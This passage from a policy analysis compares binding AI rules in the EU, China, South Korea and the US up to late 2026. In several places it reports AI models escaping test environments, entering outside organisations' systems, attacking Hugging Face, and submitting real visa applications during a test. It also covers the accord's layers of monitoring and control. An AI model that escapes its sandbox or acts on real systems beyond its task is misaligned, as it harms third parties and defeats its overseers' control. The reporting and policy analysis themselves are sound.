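Article 55 leaves many details unspecified, such as how thorough an evaluation must be, so independent experts wrote a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can sign it to show how they comply with the Act, or they can comply in another way.

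Companies also lobbied over the Code. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process".

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still had to comply with the Act, and the Commission had indicated that companies that did not sign could expect more questions. Meta accepted that disadvantage while most of its rivals signed, which makes its opposition credible. It is less clear which part of the Code Meta opposed most.

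xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was easier to read because it signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions overreach and other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation. This suggests that xAI found the copyright rules more costly than the safety rules. It does not prove that xAI wanted the safety rules, since Article 55 would have applied to its largest models anyway.

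OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code. Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, principles the company had long supported. Google signed but complained that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. Google's signature is weak evidence that it wanted the law, because the Act was already in force and the Code made it easier to predict what would count as compliance.

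### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the office sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. Developers can be fined for misleading answers.

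On 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel of 60 independent experts for a special meeting on loss of control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). The break-in at Hugging Face had happened only weeks before, and Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, relays a Euronews report, which she had not verified, that the office had found documents that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests.

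On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she admitted the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that she said companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

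By early December it had not announced a fine or an order against any developer over these duties. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so this is weak evidence about whether it will act. Edwin Weijdema, of the software company Veeam, predicted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that the first year would bring more corrective orders than large fines. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

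#### Whether the Act covers tests

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so lawyers quoted in the press argue that it does not cover incidents during testing. A Commission official replied, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

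The Act's text partly supports both sides. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that arise from a model's development. But Article 55 applies to developers of models on the market, so it may not cover a model that nobody has released. A court may have to decide. If the companies win, the Act will have a serious gap, because a model able to escape human control could do so before its release.

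#### Dependence on what companies report

In an open letter that Uuk describes, three policy organisations urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to develop ways to check facts such as the computing power used in training.

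The AI Office has limited staff for that work. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff members worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The office has also opened a channel for employees to report violations anonymously, which could help when a company conceals an incident but not when the company has failed to notice it.

### What the Omnibus delayed

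In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Most of these rules had been due in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and the AI Office began enforcing them on schedule.

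The amendments also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is more than double the maximum fine for ignoring systemic risk.

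The EU therefore postponed much of the product safety regime that the Act was written to create, while it enforced the later rules on models. The high-risk rules affect many more companies, and the technical standards for applying them were not ready, whereas the duties for models had already been in force for a year. The postponement therefore does not show that officials had come to care more about catastrophe than about rights. The new ban also shows that a familiar harm could still lead quickly to a strict rule.

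### Whether the safety frame produced the duties

The 2021 proposal did not anticipate the dangers posed by advanced models, although Virkkunen said in August 2026 that "Europe anticipated this development", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The duties for general-purpose models came later, so the safety frame could have influenced them, but the success of ChatGPT and the fact that a bill was already in progress could also explain much of what happened.

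The order of events suggests that the rules came more from the bill already in progress than from regulators' acceptance of AI safety framings. Governments were drafting rules for general-purpose AI in 2022. Parliament's committees approved their proposed duties for foundation models on 11 May 2023, before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. When the negotiators reached a deal in December, the Council still described the Act as a way to make AI systems safe and respectful of fundamental rights, in a press release copied in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023).

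Accepting the safety framing did not lead governments to agree on binding rules either. France, Germany and Italy signed the Bletchley Declaration less than three weeks before they circulated their joint paper.

The final text is the best evidence that the safety frame influenced the Act. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to Parliament in September 2023. The Act's recital 110, part of its explanatory preamble, attributes concern about weapons, loss of control and models that copy themselves to "international approaches". Parliament's June 2023 list of risks had contained nothing so specific. Negotiators also dropped most rights-based duties for ordinary models in the compromise and kept duties for the most capable ones, as one would expect if fear of catastrophe had influenced them.

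But a threshold that covered GPT-4 but not Mistral's models would also have appealed to a government unconcerned about catastrophe. Explaining the pressure to agree, Benifei told IAPP that the EU was watching the British summit, the American executive order and the G7's code of conduct, and wanted to "put our chip on the table". That sounds at least as much like competition to regulate first as like fear.

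Without the safety framing, the EU would probably still have passed some rules for general-purpose models, because Parliament insisted on them, but it probably would not have created a separate class of models whose developers must guard against loss of control. If a bill had not already been close to adoption, acceptance of the framing might have led only to an institute and a promise to legislate, as it did in Britain.

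### How much the duties changed

For the leading developers, Article 55's duty to evaluate models codified existing practice. OpenAI had asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. By December, when legislators agreed on the duty, Verfassungsblog (2023) described such testing as best practice in the industry and complained that the Act did not require it of all foundation models. Five months later at Seoul, most of the leading developers voluntarily promised to evaluate their models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain similar duties.

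The Code of Practice made this duty more demanding. Signatories must normally use independent outside evaluators for their most capable models and give the AI Office a safety report by the time they release one. If the Code and the enforcement powers had applied when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company would have had to give the office a report by the release date, though the Code allows a short extension in some cases. The public might still have had to wait, since the full report goes to the office. The deadline constrains a company that would otherwise release first and report later, and the duty to evaluate constrains a developer that never tested its models seriously.

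The EU is at *accepted in institutions* on the acceptance scale, because it has a scientific panel that can issue alerts about systemic risks and a team within the AI Office that works on safety. Its duties for the most capable models are at *law in force* on the binding scale. The Commission first used its powers when it requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has not yet held either company responsible for a breach. A fine or a corrective order would move the EU to *law enforced*.

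## Binding AI rules in China and South Korea

China had binding AI rules before most governments had said anything about catastrophic AI, so regulators don't have to accept the safety framing before they make binding rules. Acceptance isn't enough to produce them either, since China's official warnings about loss of control have not yet led to duties for developers. South Korea hosted a summit on catastrophic AI risk in May 2024 and passed a broad AI law seven months later.

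### Four sets of Chinese rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on most AI rules and usually issues them jointly with other agencies. As Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) noted, China has no unified AI law. It regulates one kind of service at a time.

| Rules, with date in force | Main concerns | Main duties | Penalties |
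|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | Public opinion, addiction, unfair pricing, treatment of delivery workers | Register algorithms that can sway public opinion; let users switch recommendations off | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), suspension of updates |
| Synthetic content, January 2023 | Fake news, fraud, damage to reputations | Label content that could mislead the public; verify users' identities | Those in existing laws |
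| Generative services, August 2023 | Illegal or politically unacceptable output, unlawful training data | Keep output in line with "core socialist values"; assess and register services that can sway public opinion | Those in existing laws; otherwise warnings and suspension |
| Human-like interaction services, July 2026 | Emotional dependence, information security | Detect risks to users and respond; make it easy to leave a conversation | Liability for providers |

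The newest rules cover companion chatbots. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that prompted them. The duties in the table come from Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

Sheehan and Singer (2025) conclude in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and that worries about privacy, discrimination and jobs have played a supplementary part. What triggers the rules' requirements supports this reading, because it depends more on a service's audience than on its model's capabilities. For example, the draft rules on human-like AI required a security assessment when a service reached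 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Baker Botts, *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI*, 2026). The 2023 generative AI rules do not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use, however dangerous the model is.

China therefore shows that a government can pass binding AI rules without accepting the safety framing, but not whether a government would pass rules specifically to prevent catastrophe without accepting that framing.

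### Where loss of control appears

Chinese officials have also described catastrophic risks from AI in some detail. In September 2024, a standards committee under the CAC published the AI Safety Governance Framework. It stated that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, competing with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story published by Prothom Alo. The September 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. It also warned that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and it recommended "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

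The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to voluntary American guidance, but expect China to turn it into binding standards much faster. The first version gives them some support, since the committee published a draft list of the necessary standards within four months, and some of those standards have taken effect. But the ones in effect deal with labelling AI-generated content, which China already regulated, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly standards on loss of control would follow.

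#### Speeches

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had also got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

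Other officials use the same vocabulary for different dangers. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published a list of AI risks that month. As reported in ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026), the list includes false content, cyber attacks, data leaks, manipulation of public opinion and military use, but not AI that escapes human control.

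The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the difficulty because it means both "safety" and "security". Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appear unusually often near it in official texts from 2023 to 2025. "Stability" ranked first and "testing" second. The texts included rules on content, so the result partly reflects what China already regulated. Still, a Chinese official who promises AI "safety" may have rumours in mind. Xi and Wang were clearer because they mentioned human control and models escaping.

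#### What binds developers

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, carries penalties, but its new Article 20, which covers AI, imposes duties only on the state and none on developers. The state must support research and computing power and "strengthen risk monitoring, assessment, and safety supervision", as translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025). The amendment also raised the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure to 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million), according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). That fine applies to ordinary cybersecurity failures, whether or not AI is involved.

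China's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closer to the safety frame. They list "operational loss of control" as a risk and call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. Reuters describes these as requirements but mentions no penalty, so they look more like instructions that a later rule could enforce. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the standard also covers loss of control, it would be China's clearest binding rule based on the safety frame.

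Whether AI guidance is binding or voluntary may matter less in China than elsewhere, because the CAC decides which chatbots can open to the public and companies therefore have good reason to follow its advice. Experts from Alibaba and Huawei also helped write the 2025 framework. But informal pressure is hard for outsiders to observe, and two years after the first framework, China still had no rule requiring developers to test for loss of control. Regulators' stated acceptance of the safety framing was therefore not enough to produce such a rule, at least over that period.

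#### A rule that borrows the language of safety

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to transfer a large model's core technology abroad if the model took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked among the world's ten best on some measure. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls would help "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

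Part of this package already binds companies, which have had to register such exports since the day of the announcement, although the list itself was still a proposal in early December. But the controls don't apply to a company that keeps its model in China, even if the model is unsafe. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the controls on frontier models as chiefly a way to protect intellectual property. That is more plausible than the ministry's safety explanation, at least for large models. A separate ban on exporting AI tools for attacks on critical infrastructure fits the safety explanation better.

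### Looking for opposition in China

Companies in China seldom oppose a rule in public. After the CAC published its draft on human-like services in December 2025, Proceso's *China advierte sobre riesgos del uso de IA y propone nuevas reglas* (2025) reported that Alibaba supported clear standards, Tencent would keep adjusting its systems to the rules, and Baidu was in contact with regulators. A company that opposed the draft could have said the same, so the statements are almost no evidence of what the companies wanted.

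Changes between a draft and the final text are better evidence. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final version in July.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development as well as use of products for the public | Exempts development and use without a service to the public |
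| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Take measures such as retraining, with no fixed deadline |
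| Users | Must give their real identity | No such duty in these rules |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No amount in these rules |

All six changes made the rules easier for companies to follow. Two removed demands that no developer could have met, since language models make factual errors and nobody can guarantee the truth of billions of web pages. The regulators made almost no political concessions. The final text still required output to reflect core socialist values and banned calls to overthrow the political system. This suggests they would bargain over costs and deadlines but not political control.

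It is harder to say who persuaded the regulators to soften the draft. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but seven agencies issued the final text, including the economic planner and the ministries for science and industry. Those agencies may have wanted lighter rules because China was behind the United States in AI, regardless of what companies said. Chinese legal scholars also criticised the draft. A regulator that expects to compromise may also propose stricter rules than it wants, in which case the changes make the opposition look stronger than it was.

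The comparison can also miss opposition, because it shows only requests that came after the draft and that regulators granted. It does not show when a company got a clause removed before the draft was published, or asked for a change and was refused. American cases are easier to study because companies publish letters listing the amendments they want, including those they do not get.

The rules on human-like AI changed in a similar direction. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the final text of April 2026 left out customer service bots and productivity tools and covered only services that offer sustained emotional interaction. That account miscounts the agencies that issued the rules, so it deserves some caution. The rules still constrained ByteDance and Alibaba. In July the South China Morning Post reported that both companies would disable custom human-like agents before the rules took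 effect.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act requires providers of generative AI to disclose its use to users and label its output. Operators of "high-impact" AI must arrange human oversight and safety measures. Developers of "high-performance" AI, the Korean term for frontier models, have separate safety duties under Article 32.

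Article 32 applies to systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold the government set by decree. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for safety incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Officials called this a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), which is true only among countries, because similar duties were already in force in the European Union and California.

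The Korean threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, so a model trained with 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but would not be covered by Article 32. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10<sup>26</sup> by October 2026, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Some American models probably exceed the threshold, so the duty, if it applies to any company, falls mainly on foreign ones.

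Whether AI counts as "high-impact" depends on its use. The category covers fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and loans, and a company unsure about its system can ask the ministry. But according to ZUM News, the government said that only autonomous vehicles at Level 4 or above, which can drive themselves without a human ready to take over, currently met the standard.

#### Fines and the grace period

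The largest fine under South Korea's Framework Act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative in Korea, or disobeying an order from the minister. A developer that never assessed its model's risks would therefore be fined only if the ministry ordered an assessment and the developer refused. The EU's fines for comparable failures rise with turnover and can reach hundreds of millions of euros.

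Even these fines are on hold for at least a year. The International Trade Administration, an American government agency, reports that the ministry will also generally postpone investigations, except where there is serious harm such as loss of life. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* claims that investigations can go ahead as normal, but the American agency is more reliable, and ZUM News also reports that the ministry deferred its investigative powers.

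Delaying enforcement does not prove that a government is not serious. The EU's AI Office also had to wait a year before it could enforce its rules for models. But Korean officials were unusually frank about their aim. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes the ministry's promise, in its own documents, of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Yoo (2025), *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry did refuse calls to suspend the duties themselves in December 2025. Companies therefore have legal duties but, for now, face little risk if they neglect them.

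#### Amendments

The first amendments to South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 21 July 2026. They require public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and add support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Neither change concerns frontier models.

Legislators have since proposed stricter rules. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. One, from the conservative Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argued that the Act lacked a proper system for high-risk models, although Article 32 had been in force for six months. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what their agents may do. Both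 were still before the Assembly in August.

Such bills are a small part of the Assembly's work on AI. By 19 October, its members and the government had introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI since the current Assembly began in 2024. OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* reports that the national AI committee counted 15 of them as measures for safety and trust, against 157 to develop AI or spread its use. In November the committee set up a task force on superintelligence, which is to propose ten additions to the national AI plan by June 2027, but the committee did not promise a law.

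### Where the Korean safety duties came from

The safety frame did not produce the Act as a whole. OECD (2026) dates the first bill to July 2020, nearly four years before the Seoul summit, and reports that the Assembly merged 19 bills into the final text. Much of that text provides for research, data, industrial clusters and help for small firms. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, praised this industrial policy and criticised the regulatory part, including its "blunt" computing threshold.

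Article 32 is more likely to reflect the summit's influence. At Seoul, 27 governments planned to identify thresholds for severe risk, and South Korea then passed a law that contains one. The government also founded an AI safety institute in November 2024, and the Act gave it a legal basis. But the ministers at Seoul had discussed dangerous capabilities, whereas the threshold in Article 32 is based on computation, like the one in the EU's AI Act, which had become law in the summer of 2024. The number matches the one in an American executive order of 2023. Korean politicians probably found a safety clause more attractive because of the summit but took its form from foreign laws.

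Industrial policy best explains why the clause is so weak. The Assembly left the threshold to the government, and the decree was developed under President Lee Jae-myung, whose officials promised "minimum necessary regulation". The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wanted work on safety to keep pace with the technology, but wrote in September 2026 that a country trying to catch up "cannot afford to slow down", according to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026). Without the safety frame, Korea would almost certainly still have an AI Basic Act, but probably one without Article 32.

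China is at *accepted in words* on the acceptance scale. Its framework covers AI risks in general, so it does not meet the stricter test for *accepted in institutions*, though the work on agent safety could soon change that. Its binding AI rules are at *law in force*, but those based on the safety framing have got only as far as a draft standard for agents, the equivalent of *bill proposed*. South Korea is at *accepted in institutions* and *law in force*. Article 32 mostly codifies what leading developers already do, since they had promised in Seoul to assess and reduce severe risks. The duty to report to a ministry goes further, but the ministry has postponed the penalties for ignoring it.

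## The White House: from the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

South Korea wrote a safety duty into law and then postponed the penalties. President Joe Biden created a similar duty in 2023 without asking Congress for a new law, and Donald Trump abolished it on his first day back in office. By October 2026, Trump had accepted part of the safety framing he had rejected, signing a safety accord with AI companies and appointing a task force.

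### Biden's pledges and one legal duty

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. These included letting outsiders help test models before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies joined that September. The companies presented the promises as lasting until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

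Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The average company earned just over half the available points overall, but only 17 per cent of those for protecting model weights. The second figure may be low partly because companies have good reasons not to publish their defences.

Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Most of it told federal agencies to write guidance, hire experts and study risks. An executive order can bind companies only where Congress has already given the president the power to do so. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry to judge whether the country can meet its defence needs, with criminal penalties for those who refuse.

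Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. The order's definition of the models it covered mentioned weapons, cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception.

The reporting duty gave the government information but no power to stop a release, and the Commerce Department never finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Critics argued that a law about defence supplies could not support rules for a civilian technology, and no court settled the question.

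Still, this is one of the clearest cases of acceptance leading to a binding rule. Biden's officials had accepted the danger before the rule was made, no other AI bill was available to impose the duty, and a definition that mentions evading human control makes little sense without the safety framing.

### Revocation, and testing under another name

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Republican platform had promised, and the reporting duty ended with it. The duty was easy to remove because Biden had avoided Congress to act quickly. Repealing a statute would have required a vote in both houses.

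Biden's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said its standards would no longer limit innovators. But the centre kept testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and made new testing agreements with developers in May 2026. Officials worried about foreign spies and criminals also wanted these tests, so the tests did not depend on officials who feared a catastrophe.

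### The order of June 2026 and what followed

Trump's policy changed after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 2 June he signed an order that let developers volunteer powerful models for government review before release. That week, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the plan included a "reverse federalism" that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones.

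The June order said it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the government created one anyway. The centre is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, but it bases its case on a sequence of public events.

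| Event in 2026 | Resemblance to licensing | Weakness in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June: the Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | The public loses access to both | The government acted after release, against a company it was already fighting in court |
| 26 June: OpenAI shows GPT-5.6 only to selected partners | The government asked for the limit and learned who the partners were | OpenAI agreed, so nobody knows what a refusal would have cost |
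| 8 July: Axios reports a government "green light" for a broad launch | The launch waited for approval | The government published no decision and no criteria |
| Early August: officials finish the voluntary framework | Review becomes a standing procedure | The text is secret, so outsiders cannot check what it demands |

Altman made plain that the limited launch in June was not OpenAI's choice. He called it "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. The government had recently forced Anthropic's products off the market, and the Center for American Progress is right that a request from that government is hard to treat as an ordinary one.

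"System" is too strong a word for these events. A licensing system applies to every developer in a class, and developers know they must get permission. The public record in the centre's article contains one punishment and one launch that waited 12 days for approval. As Conner himself acknowledges, the punishment, which took the form of export controls, may have had another motive. It may have been retaliation, since the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February and wanted to label it a "supply chain risk", or it may have been a response to one unusually capable model. A developer that released a model against the government's wishes would provide a better test.

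Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to a president having the power to hold back a model without published standards or court review. An administration could then delay one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested, and nobody outside the administration would know why.

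Secrecy also caused trouble within the industry. A small developer cannot plan for rules it has not seen. Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House on 4 August to end confusion about the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were unhappy with the result.

### The argument of September 2026

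On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it advanced, and governments to cooperate internationally. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators without waiting for other companies. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

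Musk's three-word endorsement committed xAI to nothing. The promise of embedded evaluators is better evidence, because outsiders can see whether the evaluators arrive and ask them what they were allowed to examine. Support for a joint slowdown is harder to interpret, because a chief executive may sincerely want everyone to slow down but refuse to go first, and may also like the idea because it would preserve the company's lead.

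Trump dismissed the alarm as a "hoax". By 14 September, Axios reported, he had also declared that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Trump's allies had a more developed objection, which David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, made in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. The reasoning is that a large company may welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule takes a larger share of its rivals' revenue. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, for example, a company with revenue of $20 billion pays 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with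 revenue of $50 million pays 40 per cent.

### Four layers of control

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six industry leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety document. The accord began with a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg sent other executives a draft before they met Trump on 29 September. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Politico's sources called him its chief architect, and that two of them said administration officials and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, helped shape the text.

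Huang, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon among those who attended without signing.

The name can mislead because, on the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new official term covers ordinary AI products, so an official who uses it does not necessarily expect machines to surpass people.

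In the one-page accord, each company promises four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises them, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes them at length.

| Layer | Promise | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | How dangerous a model may be, and what to do with one that is too dangerous |
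| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | How far the team must be independent of the people who build the models |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who chooses and pays the auditor, and whether the public sees the findings |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | What makes a director independent |

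Companies must also monitor their models' "alignment", meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. This idea comes directly from AI safety research, and the president endorsed it after speaking of a hoax earlier that month.

Because the accord is short, the questions it leaves open matter more. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories have no common auditor or testing method, and Stan adds that they face no penalties or timetable. An auditor that the company hires and can replace has a reason to be lenient. The fourth layer is particularly weak at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can therefore replace directors.

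None of the accord's four layers requires a company to withhold a model. This makes the accord weaker than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to hold back a model in the extreme case. The accord is firmer than Seoul on outside audits and board committees. Many developers already had internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring notes, so the first two layers mostly record existing practice.

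The signatories added that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." In 2023 the companies had treated regulation as the event that would end their promises, but by 2026 they described it only as a possibility. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding".

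### What the task force has done

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to make recommendations. They are therefore due around 12 February 2027.

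#### Reporting incidents

The task force faced an incident before it had formally met. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, 19 of them in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to complete a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

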